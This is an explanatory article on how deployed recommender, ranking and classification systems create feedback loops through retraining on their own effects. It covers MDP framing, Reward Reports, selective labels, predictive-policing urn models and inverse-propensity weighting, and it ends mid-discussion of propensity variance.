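# Feedback loops and long-term effects of deployed recommender and ranking systems

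## How a deployed system comes to learn from its own effects

A recommender system chooses a few items to show a particular person from a large stock of videos, songs, articles or goods. A ranking system puts items in order, as a search engine does with web pages. A classification system sorts people or cases into categories, and an organisation acts on the result, as when a bank decides whether to lend or a police force decides which districts to patrol. In all three, a statistical model fitted to records of past cases predicts what someone will do (click, buy, repay), and a rule turns the prediction into an action. This rule for going from observation to action is the system's policy.

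Once a recommender or ranking system is in use, many of its new records are users' reactions to its earlier choices. Engineers periodically retrain the model on the newer records, and the retrained model makes the next choices. This cycle is a feedback loop. Over many rounds, it can change what the system shows, what its users want and who its users are, although nobody designed it to do so.

### Once round the cycle

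Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe the cycle at one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. When a user opens the app or swipes, the phone requests more videos from the server. The system narrows a pool of billions to several million candidates. For each candidate, a model predicts how long the user would watch and whether they would like or share it. The platform combines these predictions into one score, using weights that reflect its business goals, and sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to the phone. Many platforms add another stage after scoring. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on training industrial recommenders, describes a re-ranking step that adjusts the list for diversity, fairness or revenue.

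The score itself comes largely from past behaviour. In a classic version, which De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, set out, the model gives each user $u$ a list of numbers $p_u$ and each item $i$ a list $q_i$, and the score is their inner product:

$$s(u,i) = p_u^{\top} q_i$$

The training procedure sets these numbers to the values that best reproduce the recorded reactions, so an item scores high when its numbers resemble those of items that the user and similar users responded to before.

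The Chinese platform shows a typical user about 400 videos a day, and the user watches 120 of them for five seconds or more. The platform logs what it showed and the user's engagement, meaning clicks, watch time, likes and shares. Engineers retrain the model on this log and deploy the result. They usually use supervised learning, which makes the model's predictions match the recorded reactions as closely as possible. The log covers only exposure, meaning what the user saw, so a missing click on a video may mean that the user did not care for it or that the system never showed it.

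Classifiers can create the same feedback loop through decisions instead of rankings. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes the simplest case, in which a model computes a prediction $\hat{y} = f(x)$ from a person's features $x$, and the decision is positive if $\hat{y}$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. For example, a lender approves applicants whose predicted chance of repayment exceeds $\tau$, observes who repays, adds those cases to the training data, and retrains the model. Refused applicants receive no loan to repay or default on, so the training data contain no outcomes for them.

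No step in this cycle measures how the system's choices affected people or the log, and most research hasn't measured this either. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) screened 347 papers and found 24 that tested a remedy for bias over repeated retraining or on live users. It also cites an earlier survey in which 115 of 127 studies tested their methods offline, without updating the model. The earlier survey is better evidence of the gap, because many of the papers excluded from the 2025 review did not deal with feedback loops.

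### How an early lead turns into evidence

Suppose two videos, A and B, are equally good, and each gets clicks from 10% of the people who see it. The system shows each video 100 times. By chance, A gets 12 clicks and B gets 8, instead of the expected 10 each. A gap of at least four clicks occurs in about two out of five such trials. The ranker sorts by click count, so A gets the next 1,000 showings and collects about 100 more clicks, which brings the totals to about 112 for A and 8 for B.

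The extra 1,000 showings contain no information about B, so the result only appears to confirm the first ranking. If the system had split those showings evenly, the counts would have been about 62 and 58.

Dividing clicks by showings shrinks the gap between A and B but does not reverse it. A's click rate is now about 10.2% (112 out of 1,100), while B's is still 8%. A system that sorts by rate will keep showing A, whose estimate will settle near its true value of 10% and almost never drop below 8%. B's estimate cannot recover, because only new showings of B could correct it. Collecting more data in the same way does not help, because all of it is about A.

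Viewers lose nothing here, because A is as good as B, but B's creator loses nearly the whole audience. If B had been the better video, perhaps with a true rate of 12%, and had the same unlucky start, viewers would have lost out too, and the log would look the same.

### Five places where a decision feeds back

In the two-video case, the system's choices determine which reactions enter the data, but decisions can also feed back in other ways. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) distinguish five loops by which part of the process a decision alters. These five loops covered every example they found in 27 papers on the subject.

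| Loop | What the decision alters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who is there next time | Users whom a platform shows nothing of interest leave, and the platform stops hearing from people like them. |
| Individual | The person's real traits or opinions | A reader's view of a political issue shifts with the articles that a recommender selects. |
| Feature | The recorded description of the person | A borrower repays a loan, and the credit score that the next lender reads goes up. |
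| Outcome | The result, before anyone observes it | A lender charges a supposedly risky applicant more interest, which makes default likelier. |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | Police record crime where they patrol, so a crime-prediction model learns little about other districts. |

The individual and feature loops are easy to confuse, but a credit score can rise without any change in the borrower's ability to repay. Several loops can run at once, and all five can occur in lending.

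Pagan and colleagues then simulated each loop in a toy recommender with 1,000 users and a single item. Each user has an interest in the item between 0 and 1, and the average is 0.7 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 2. A logistic regression (a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes) estimates from past clicks whether a user is interested; group membership is not one of its inputs. The system shows the item if the estimate exceeds 0.5, and it retrains after every round.

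To model the sampling loop, the simulation has any user who does not get the item quit, and a newcomer takes the empty place. The probability that the newcomer belongs to group 1 equals group 1's current share of the platform, which represents people's tendency to join where others like them already are. The run began with 496 users in group 1 and 504 in group 2. After 10,000 steps, group 2 had shrunk to 89 users, or 8.9% of the platform, and it stayed at about that level. The users who remained in both groups were the ones interested in the item. An analyst who surveyed only active users would therefore find that group 2 liked the item, and might not realize how many of its members had left.

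This result comes mostly from the harsh exit rule. Measurement error plays no part, since the simulated features record interest exactly. If interest follows a bell curve with the stated averages and the simulation's standard deviation of 0.15, only about 9% of group 2 start above the 0.5 line, compared with about 91% of group 1. Even if half the newcomers came from each group, group 2 would end up as roughly 9% of users.

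A later version of the same example, by De Pasquale and colleagues, uses a much smaller gap, with one group having a 50% chance of a recommendation and the other 40%. The group with the lower chance still dwindles, but in this version the result depends heavily on the rule for newcomers. If each round is an independent draw and newcomers come equally from both groups, the shares should settle near 55% and 45%. Two simulations can therefore produce nearly the same result from different assumptions, and anyone applying the lesson to a real platform has to find out which assumption holds there.

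### Changed data, changed people, changed mix

Suppose a platform has 1,000 users, of whom 200 are keen on cycling and click on 40% of the cycling videos they see. The other 800 click on 5%. While the system shows cycling videos to everyone equally, the logged click rate for those videos is 12%. A year later it is 26%, and at least three different histories could explain the increase.

- The data changed. Users are exactly as they were, but the retrained system now directs 60% of its cycling videos to the 200 enthusiasts, where it used to direct 20%.
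- The people changed. The system still shows the videos to everyone equally, and 400 of the indifferent users have become enthusiasts.
- The mix changed. Nobody's tastes moved, but 667 of the 800 indifferent users have left.

Each of these would produce a 26% click rate, so they can't be distinguished by click rate alone. They also call for different responses. Showing cycling videos to a random sample of current users would identify the first case, because the rate would fall back to 12% in that case but stay at 26% in the other two. Following the same individuals over time would then show whether the rate rose because users were converted or because others left.

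Of the five loops, the sampling loop changes the mix of people, the individual loop changes the people themselves, and the feature, outcome and model loops change the data. The outcome loop is especially misleading because the logged behaviour is real. In the simulation by Pagan and colleagues, a recommendation raised the chance of a click by 20% and the lack of one lowered it by 20%, with no effect on underlying interest. The retrained model learned to predict clicks, so its estimates of interest ended up about 0.2 too high for group 1 and 0.2 too low for group 2.

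Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, propose measuring three quantities separately: what the system shows, what people engage with and what they think. Public argument about filter bubbles often conflates these. A study may show that a feed has narrowed without showing that anyone's opinions changed. Stray and colleagues also point out that the algorithm determines only one link in the loop, the one from engagement to what appears next. The other two depend on human psychology and on everything else in people's lives.

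Even a large randomised experiment can leave viewing histories that mix users' preferences with the effects of earlier recommendations. For a week in spring 2022, the platform that Luo and colleagues studied gave a small ranking bonus to videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed. The bonus applied to a random 10% of users, only between 1 and 5 a.m., and stopped for each user once one such video had appeared. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the week, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treated group than in the control group, the opposite of what the campaign intended. Eight weeks after the bonus ended, it was still 3.6% higher. The treated users' feeds also had a larger share of games, anime and sports, categories close to celebrity entertainment in users' earlier viewing.

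Luo and colleagues conclude that the system had been showing some users too little celebrity content because it lacked evidence of their interest, and that it updated what it served once they reacted to the videos. Random assignment makes the effect on usage hard to dispute. The mechanism is less certain because it was inferred from users' feeds and behaviour, without directly observing the model's updates. Treated users also played a larger fraction of what the system served them in almost every category. Better matching would have this effect, but so would a change in the users, such as a new habit of staying up late.

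Feedback can also correct errors. In another run of the simulation by Pagan and colleagues, both groups had the same average interest, but the initial records understated group 2's by 0.2. Each round of recommendations produced new, accurate evidence, which the feature loop added to the records, and after 50,000 steps the error had almost disappeared. Without the loop, the records would have stayed wrong. For this reason, Pagan and colleagues focus on where a loop settles and whether that outcome is good, and give less weight to the usual labels of "positive" and "negative" feedback.

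Anyone analysing a system that learns from its own effects has to answer a series of questions in order, because later answers depend on earlier ones. The first questions are what the system observes, what it can choose, and how far ahead consequences count. These are the ingredients of a Markov decision process, the standard model of repeated decisions. The next questions are which of its data the system selected itself, and with what probability. The analyst then has to ask how users change in response, and how creators, sellers and the people the system scores change. After that come the questions of where repeated retraining leads and whether simulations and live experiments agree. The last questions are what the system should optimise and whether it gains by changing its users.

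## Describing the system as a sequence of decisions

A Markov decision process (MDP) treats repeated decisions as moves from one situation, or state, to the next. At step $t$ the world is in state $s_t$. The decision-maker takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, which is a single number, and the world moves to state $s_{t+1}$. Chance may play a part, so the model gives each possible next state a probability. These probabilities depend on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier:

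$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) calls this property memorylessness. Whether it holds depends on what the state includes. A car's position is not enough, because a parked car and a speeding car at the same spot will soon be in different places. A state that includes both position and velocity comes close to being memoryless.

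The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps counted, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor of at most 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a click ten steps from now counts about a third as much as a click now. A policy with $H = 1$ is called myopic because it is based only on the immediate reward.

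A recommender has a record of what a user did, but it cannot observe the user's interests, which are part of the state. The partially observed version of the model therefore adds an observation $o_t$ that depends on the state, and the policy chooses each action based on the history of observations. A common simplification is to treat recent history as if it were the state.

### The parts for a recommender

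For a short-video app like the Chinese platform described earlier, the parts might look like this.

| Part | In a short-video app |
|---|---|
| State | Each user's interests, the catalogue, the log so far and the model now in use |
| Observation | What the user has watched, skipped, liked and searched for |
| Action | The list of videos sent to the phone |
| Transition | Interests shift, users leave, creators add videos, the log grows, and from time to time engineers replace the model |
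| Reward | Whatever the training loss, the score weights and the launch metrics together favour |

The state includes the current model, even though the model does the choosing, because the model changes with every retraining. The policy is then the rule "score every candidate with the current model and send the top 20", which stays the same for years, and retraining is part of what happens between steps. If the state left out the model, the analyst would have to describe a new policy after every update.

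The reward is harder to identify, because the company may never have written one down. It has to be inferred from the training loss, which favours accurate predictions, the score weights, which favour some reactions over others, and the launch metrics, which engineers compare in a live test before they release a new version. Suppose they keep a version only if users open the app on more days during a two-week test. The model still ranks items by the predicted next reaction, but the company has selected it for its results over two weeks. In the public policy white paper *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) call this kind of selection "human-driven RL". A description of the system should state both the model's time horizon and the company's.

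The same app can also be described on a slower timescale, where each step is one round of retraining. The state is the whole population's behaviour, the action is the model the engineers deploy, and the policy is their rule for fitting the next model. The reward is the deployed model's accuracy on the data collected after it is deployed. This description is useful for studying where retraining leads, while the faster one is useful for questions about individual users.

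### Why nobody has to have used reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of methods that find a policy by trying actions and observing the rewards that follow. The problem these methods solve is usually stated as a Markov decision process (MDP), but an MDP can also describe systems built without RL. Methods differ in how much of the problem they take into account.

| Method | What it chooses | What the choice affects, as the method models it | Horizon |
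|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | A prediction | Nothing | One step |
| Contextual bandit | An action for each visitor | Which rewards it gets to see | Long, but only for the sake of learning |
| Repeated retraining | A new model each round | Nothing, although the real data do change | One step |
| Offline RL | A policy, from a fixed log | Later states | Long |
| Full RL | A policy, by trial and error | Later states | Long |

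In supervised learning, the prediction is the action, its accuracy is the reward, and the prediction doesn't affect which case comes next. In a bandit problem, the system chooses among several actions and observes the reward only for the one it chose. For example, an advertising system uses information about a visitor to pick an advertisement, then records whether the visitor clicks on it. Trying advertisements with uncertain click rates can be useful because the results inform choices for later visitors. But the bandit model assumes that the choice of advertisement doesn't affect what kind of people visit later.

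Repeated retraining treats each new batch of data as if the system's earlier rankings had not influenced it, although they did. The ranker also considers only the user's next reaction. In terms of a Markov decision process (MDP), it follows a myopic policy in an environment that its own actions change.

According to the white paper by Gilbert and colleagues, most large platforms in 2022 used supervised predictions and hand-written ranking rules instead of full reinforcement learning (RL). They list the obstacles to full RL: there were millions of videos to choose among, human behaviour depends on things no app can measure, and the models were too large to retrain more than once a day. Google, however, was already developing recommenders with RL.

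### Two topics, two horizons

Suppose an app shows a user one topic per round, either A or B, and its only objective is clicks. Whenever the app shows B, the user clicks with probability 0.55. The click probability for A starts at 0.50 and rises by 0.02 each time the app shows A, up to 0.90.

A myopic policy shows B because its click probability is 0.55 and A's is 0.50. Nothing has changed by the next round, so the policy shows B again, and its expected total over 50 rounds is 27.5 clicks. A policy that shows only A does worse at first, but A's click probability reaches 0.90 at its 21st showing. The expected total is 14.7 clicks in the first 21 rounds and 26.1 in the other 29, or 40.8 overall.

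The break-even point comes early. Over $H$ rounds, as long as A stays below its ceiling, showing only A yields

$$0.50H + 0.01H(H-1)$$

expected clicks, against $0.55H$ for B. The two are equal at six rounds. With a horizon of five or fewer the best plan is all B, and with seven or more it is all A. Mixing the two does not help, because each showing of A makes every later showing of A worth more.

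Optimizing the same click objective therefore changes the user only when the horizon is long. The extra 13.3 clicks all come from that change. Click counts don't measure whether the change is welcome, since they could be the same whether the user discovered jazz or picked up a gambling habit.

A short horizon also protects users less than it appears to. Suppose the user searches for A once and then sees it twice in a promoted slot. The probability is now 0.56, so a myopic policy with accurate estimates switches to A and keeps showing it until the user reaches 0.90. In the white paper, Gilbert and colleagues argue that bandit algorithms lack the capacity to plan manipulation over long horizons. They are right about planning, but a bandit that tries A three times while exploring will also end up moving this user to 0.90.

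Engineers can also lengthen the horizon by running longer tests, without changing the algorithm. If they compare an all-A ranker with an all-B ranker for five rounds, B gets more expected clicks, 2.75 to 2.70. If they run the test for 50 rounds, A gets more, so they launch A.

### Action, objective, adaptation and three kinds of feedback

Gilbert and colleagues describe a deployed system in terms of action, objective and adaptation. The action is what someone or something does because of a prediction. In their example, drivers filled the streets of Los Gatos, California, because routing apps had predicted a short cut there. The objective is the purpose of the action, and it can matter more than the model. The same traffic model recommends different routes depending on whether the goal is to save time or fuel, and a feed that promotes posts likely to get "likes" differs greatly from one that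 promotes posts likely to get long comments. Adaptation means updating the system with data from its own operation, as when a music service follows a listener's changing taste.

They then distinguish three kinds of feedback, which the white paper illustrates with a thermostat.

- Control feedback runs from what the system observes to what it does. An ordinary thermostat turns on the furnace when the room gets cold, by a rule that never changes.
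- Behaviour feedback runs from the results to the rule. A smart thermostat checks how steady it has kept the temperature and adjusts how quickly it turns on the furnace.
- Exogenous feedback works through the surrounding world. Once many homes have smart thermostats, people's idea of a comfortable home may shift, and so may the load on the power grid.

In a video app, the feed changes after the user skips a video, engineers retrain the model on the week's log, and creators start making videos that provoke outrage because the app recommends them.

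This classification sorts effects by what the designers took into account, whereas the five loops of Pagan and colleagues sort them by what a decision alters. In the two-topic example, the user's growing interest in A is exogenous for the myopic policy, because nothing in the system accounts for it, but it is part of what a policy that plans over 50 rounds controls. Gilbert and colleagues accept that exogenous effects could in principle be brought into the system's planning in this way, but they doubt that real systems will observe enough, or plan far enough ahead, to include them all.

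The white paper uses "control feedback" somewhat inconsistently. In the main text, the term means reacting to observations, which every contextual bandit does. The appendix describes bandits as ignoring control feedback, meaning that the model leaves out any effect of actions on later states. For any system, it is better to ask separately whether its rule reacts to the user and whether its actions change the user.

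### MovieLens as a worked description

Gilbert and colleagues propose recording all this in a document called a Reward Report. It states what a system optimises and on what assumptions, and the system's owners revise it as the system changes. The precedent was the model card, a short description of a trained model's uses and test results. Gilbert and colleagues object that a model card describes a model at one moment and doesn't record why the designers chose to learn from data at all, what they expected to happen or what evidence would change their minds.

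One of their examples is MovieLens, a film-recommendation site that a research group at the University of Minnesota has run since 1997. Gilbert and colleagues compiled this report themselves from a published history of the site, so it shows what information the format can include but not how an operator would fill it in. The format has six parts, listed below with some of the answers.

| Part | What it asks for | MovieLens |
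|---|---|---|
| System details | Owner, dates, contacts | The GroupLens research group, since August 1997 |
| Optimisation intent | Goal, horizon, metrics, known failures | Order films by expected rating, one step ahead; no known failures |
| Institutional interface | Who is affected, and how they can object | Users and researchers; users can pick among recommender models and complain on a forum |
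| Implementation | Reward, states, actions, measurement, data flow | Pages of ten films, chosen from ratings and search terms |
| Evaluation | Tests before and after release | Accuracy, diversity and popularity on past ratings |
| System maintenance | Review schedule, update triggers, changelog | Revised at each major update |

MovieLens is an ordinary supervised model that its owners retrain now and then, yet every part of an MDP has an entry. The reward for showing film $i$ to user $u$ is

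$$0.9 \cdot \mathrm{rank}(\hat{r}_{ui}) + 0.1 \cdot \mathrm{rank}(p_i)$$

where $\hat{r}_{ui}$ is the rating that the model predicts and $p_i$ is the number of ratings the film received in the past ten days. The rank function puts both on a scale from 0 to 1. A film at 0.95 for predicted rating and 0.20 for popularity scores 0.875. One at 0.90 and 0.99 scores 0.909 and appears above it, although the model expects the user to like it less.

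The popularity term creates a feedback loop. People mostly rate films that the site shows them, so a highly ranked film gets ratings that help it stay highly ranked. The report mentions that the site influences which films get ratings, but treats this as a sampling bias in the training data and does not connect it with the popularity term.

The way users enter ratings creates another loop. Since 2014, the stars that users click have also shown the predicted rating, which may pull their rating towards the prediction. Gilbert and colleagues flag this risk.

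Gilbert and colleagues name three things that can change over time: the films, the users and the users' preferences. MovieLens does not plan for any of these changes, and they consider this appropriate because the site does not aim to shift what people watch and outside causes probably matter more. That is plausible for a site with about 250,000 users, but it is an assumption, and they concede that the data could not show it to be wrong. Timestamps record when someone entered a rating, and people sometimes rate a batch of films they saw long before, so nobody can match a recommendation to the viewing that followed.

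The changelog is the part of the description that later analysts need most. Until 2003, MovieLens required new users to rate five films and filled nine of the ten places on each page with films drawn at random. From then on, it required 15 ratings and chose the films by popularity. Newcomers took 6.8 minutes on average to finish, and 12.6% never did, so the data include only people patient enough to finish. In 2014 the site dropped the requirement and asked newcomers to choose among groups of films instead. Pooling MovieLens ratings across these years therefore mixes data collected under three different ways of deciding what new users see.

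However, the changelog entry for 2014 omits the only change to the reward that the document records. The reward had depended only on predicted ratings until the 2014 version added popularity. The document describes this change in the section on performance metrics instead.

### Update triggers, and whether anyone uses the format

A Reward Report sets a regular review date and names update triggers, which are events that force an early revision. A trigger might be a metric crossing a set threshold, or a demand for an audit from a group of affected people who have the right to make one. The MovieLens report's triggers are "a large change" in figures such as monthly active users, or many complaints on the forum. Neither trigger has a numerical threshold, so the owners can always decide that it has not been met.

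A report on a traffic controller shows how triggers and changelog are meant to work together. It is based on a real research project, but Gilbert and colleagues invented the deployment, at a freeway exit in California. Within weeks of launch, the controller performs worse than in simulation, and the operators lengthen the stretch of road it plans over from 500 to 800 metres. They then notice that it slows diesel vehicles, and they start monitoring those vehicles without changing the controller. Two months later, residents of a nearby town complain about diesel vehicles on their streets. Officials find the earlier entry in the changelog and connect it to the complaints. The example illustrates exogenous feedback well, since the harm appears on streets that the controller neither observes nor counts. Because the case is invented, it is not evidence that the format would work in practice.

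The report on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022, covers a real deployment, and Gilbert and colleagues consulted the chatbot's designers. The entries on maintenance give little detail. Meta had not disclosed how often it would retrain the model, and the designers had specified no trigger for an update.

There is little sign that the format has spread. No Reward Report by an outside organisation on its own system has turned up, though companies may have written some privately. The project's website, Reward Reports, calls the format's applicability an open question and names no outside users. Hugging Face's *Brief introduction to RL documentation*, a page in an online course, teaches the format, but it was written by Nathan Lambert, one of the format's inventors. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) only lists the original paper in its references.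 Model cards have spread much further, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyses about 32,000 of them.

One likely reason is effort, since an engineer can write a model card once but must keep updating a Reward Report. Another is that a company would have to publish what it optimises. Lambert writes on the course page that private companies keep the most influential systems out of public view, so the work of documenting them falls to the public. Outsiders can describe a feed's actions fairly well, but they mostly have to guess its reward. A team can still use the six parts as an internal checklist without outside cooperation.

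### Choices that decide the answer

Two competent analysts can describe the same system differently and reach opposite conclusions about it. Most of these disagreements come from what they include in the state, how long they make each step, and whose reward they count.

A state is missing something if the user's history still helps predict behaviour after the state is known. For example, an analyst might assume that the two-topic user has a single fixed click probability for A. In the log, however, the user clicks on 59% of the first ten showings of A and 79% of the next ten. The number of earlier showings predicts the next click, so the state should include it.

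With real data, the analyst can fit one model that predicts the next reaction from the state and action, and a second that also uses the earlier history. If the second predicts clearly better for users left out of the training data for both, the state is incomplete. Exposure may have changed people, or people who saw a lot of A may have liked it from the start without the state recording this. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it proves little when everyone in the log received much the same treatment.

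Putting a user's whole history into the state solves the problem, but no two users share a whole history, so there are no repeated cases from which to estimate what happens next. A usable state is the shortest summary that leaves the rest of the history with almost no predictive value.

The time a horizon covers depends on the length of a step. At the Chinese platform's 400 videos a day, a horizon of 50 steps covers an eighth of a day's videos if each step is a video, and seven weeks if each step is a day. The effect of a discount also depends on step length. The imaginary traffic controller has a discount of 0.999 and steps of 0.2 seconds, so a reward loses half its weight when it is delayed by a little over two minutes. With daily steps, the same loss would take almost two years. It is safest to state horizons in clock time, which also makes errors easier to catch. For example, the traffic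 report divides a simulated hour into 1,800 steps of 0.2 seconds, but the correct number is 18,000.

Time steps that are too long hide the order of events. Daily totals, for example, don't show whether a user clicked before or after the feed changed. But when the steps are too short, delayed reactions are attributed to the wrong action, as when a MovieLens user enters a month of ratings in one evening.

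Which policy is best also depends on whose reward is counted. The platform may benefit from clicks, while creators want an audience and users want something worth their time. If the two-topic user would, on reflection, value a click on A at less than about two-thirds of a click on B, the policy that collects 40.8 clicks is worse for that user than the one that collects 27.5.

If an analyst guesses the reward wrongly, some decisions will not fit the guess. An analyst who assumes that the Chinese platform maximises viewing time will struggle to explain its bedtime campaign, which aimed to get people to put down their phones. Either the company also considers something besides viewing time, perhaps reputation or pressure from regulators, or it expected to gain from the campaign later.

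### Is the description too loose to test?

A sceptic can object that describing a system as an MDP explains nothing, because no observation could contradict the description. Any behaviour is optimal under some reward, such as one that gives a point for whatever the system did and nothing for the alternatives. Any process is also memoryless by construction if the state is large enough.

The objection holds for descriptions that analysts make up after the fact, but it is much weaker when they fix the state, the step and the reward before looking at new data. For example, "Interest in A rises by 0.02 with each showing" predicts a click rate of 68% at the tenth showing, and a rate of 52% would refute it. Engineers inside the company can read much of the description in the code, including the policy, the training loss and the score weights, instead of inferring it.

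An outsider who sees the app show only B cannot tell whether it considers only the immediate reward, plans five rounds ahead, or plans over years with a model in which tastes never change, because all three would produce the same log. An analyst also cannot use that log to test the claim about A's growth, because the app never showed A. Testing it requires records in which the app sometimes showed A to people for whom it would normally have chosen B, and the analyst must know how often it did so.

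## Correcting for data the system selected itself

A propensity is the probability with which a system showed an item at the time, such as how often the app showed A. When a system's own choices have skewed its log, an analyst can use propensities to work out how much of each kind of reaction is missing and correct for it.

### What the log leaves out

Users can only react to what they see, which gives the log an exposure bias. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) show in *Recommendations as Treatments* how badly this can distort a test. They built a complete table of film ratings and revealed 5% of it, making high ratings more likely to appear, as happens when people watch films they expect to like. They then scored two sets of predictions. The first wrongly gave five stars to many one-star films, and the second to the same number of four-star films. The first set was worse over the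 whole table, with an average error of 0.102 stars against 0.026 for the second, but it looked better on the revealed ratings, where the errors were 0.011 and 0.173.

Position bias affects items that the system did show, because people look at the top of a list more often than the bottom. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) simulates users who always examine the first result but examine the tenth only 10% of the time. If two equally relevant documents were in those positions, the first would get ten times as many clicks as the tenth.

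When the system decides about people, the missing data are outcomes, such as whether a refused borrower would have repaid. Similarly, an employer sees how well applicants perform only if it hires them (Wei, 2020, *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*). Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, financial auditing, content moderation and wildlife conservation.

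Retraining on such data can go badly wrong even if nobody's behaviour changes. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which every applicant would repay. Nine in ten applicants are of one type, and the model is so simple that raising the smaller type's score lowers the larger type's. Once the lender accepts only the smaller type, its data consist entirely of that type's repaid loans. Retraining then pushes the smaller type's score as high as the model allows and the larger type's as low. A more flexible model could score both types highly, but no model could learn how the larger type repays from data that leave it out.

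### Patrols and the crimes they record

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models police who patrol where they have recorded crime before. The model has one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn contains a ball for every recorded incident, coloured by district. Each day the officer draws a ball, patrols the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The chance of a discovery equals the patrolled district's true crime rate, $\lambda_A$ or $\lambda_B$.

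If the two rates are equal, the share of patrols going to A settles at a value that depends only on the starting balls and luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely.

If the rates differ, the district with the higher rate eventually gets every patrol. When the urn contains $n_A$ and $n_B$ balls, the expected share of new balls that belong to B is

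$$\frac{\lambda_B n_B}{\lambda_A n_A + \lambda_B n_B}$$

Suppose the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B. If both start with the same number of balls, 52.4% of new balls belong to B, which is B's true share of crime. But more balls for B mean more patrols there, which lead to more discoveries. When B has 60% of the balls, it gets 62.3% of the new ones, and when it has 90%, it gets 90.8%. Its share of new balls always exceeds its current share, so its share keeps climbing towards 100%.

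With rates this close, however, B's share rises extremely slowly. If both counts started equal and grew at their average rates, A's would have to grow more than three billion-fold before B had 90% of the balls. B's share rises faster when the true rates are further apart or when the system discards old records, as real systems do.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with estimated rates of drug use in Oakland, California, giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. The two districts with the most recorded incidents had estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, so patrols in proportion to crime would go to the busier district 56.7% of the time. Over 1,000 simulated days, that district's share of patrols moved towards 100%.

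Residents' reports reduce the error because they come in regardless of where police patrol. If reported and discovered incidents count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier district a long-run share of about 60%, close to the correct figure. This result depends on their assumption that reports match true crime rates and aren't affected by patrols.

Ensign and colleagues correct the data by discarding some of the incidents that officers discover. If 90% of patrols go to district A and 10% to district B, the analyst discards 90% of the incidents discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. If crime is equal in the two districts and officers discover 90 incidents in A and 10 in B, about nine from each remain. Ensign and colleagues applied this filter to the data going into PredPol, a commercial policing program, without changing the program itself. In year-long simulations,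 PredPol's predictions then fluctuated around the correct ratio, though they remained noisy.

The filter corrects for where officers go but not for what they record there. If they record twice as many offences per patrol in A for the same behaviour, the filtered data will still show twice as much crime in A.

### Inverse-propensity weighting

To avoid wasting data by discarding records, an analyst can keep them all and weight each by one divided by its propensity, so that reactions the system rarely collected count for more. Survey statisticians have used this method, called Horvitz–Thompson estimation, since the 1950s.

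Suppose a log contains $n$ showings. On showing $i$ the visitor has features $x_i$, the system shows item $a_i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. The propensity $p(b \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the system shows item $b$ to such a visitor. The estimated click rate if the system always showed $b$ is

$$\hat V(b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathbf{1}\{a_i=b\}\,c_i}{p(b \mid x_i)}$$

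where $\mathbf{1}\{a_i=b\}$ is 1 if the system showed $b$ and 0 if it showed something else. To see why this works, take a visitor who would click on $b$ with probability $\mu$. With probability $p$ the system shows $b$, and the visitor's term then averages $\mu/p$. Otherwise the term is zero. The overall average is $p \cdot \mu/p = \mu$, so the propensity cancels out.

The cancellation depends on two conditions. The propensity must be above zero for every visitor, a condition statisticians call overlap. And among visitors with the same recorded features, the system's choice must not depend on anything else that affects clicking.

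Suppose a system shows A to a random 90% of visitors and B to the rest. A gets 90 clicks from 900 showings, and B gets 15 clicks from 100.

$$\hat V(A) = \frac{90/0.9}{1000} = 0.10 \qquad \hat V(B) = \frac{15/0.1}{1000} = 0.15$$

These are the ordinary click rates, because every visitor had the same chance of seeing B. Weighting matters when the chances differ. Suppose instead that the same totals came from 200 keen visitors and 800 casual ones, and the system showed B mostly to the keen ones.

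| Visitors | Item | Propensity | Showings | Clicks | Clicks ÷ propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | A | 0.70 | 140 | 14 | 20 |
| Keen | B | 0.30 | 60 | 12 | 40 |
| Casual | A | 0.95 | 760 | 76 | 80 |
| Casual | B | 0.05 | 40 | 3 | 60 |

The weighted clicks add up to 100 for each item, so both estimates are 0.10. B's apparent lead came from its audience. The table also gives an estimate of $(40+80)/1000 = 0.12$ for showing B to keen visitors and A to casual ones, a policy that nobody has tried.

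### The price of a small propensity

In the first version of the example, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about 0.01 for A and 0.04 for B. B's lead of 0.05 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.03 to 0.13, so we can't conclude from the log that B is better. Measuring B as precisely as A would take about 15 times as many showings of B. Splitting the 1,000 showings evenly would have roughly halved the error in the comparison.

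In the second version, each click on B by a casual visitor has a weight of 20, so three of these clicks account for more than half of B's estimate. One more would have raised the estimate from 0.10 to 0.12.

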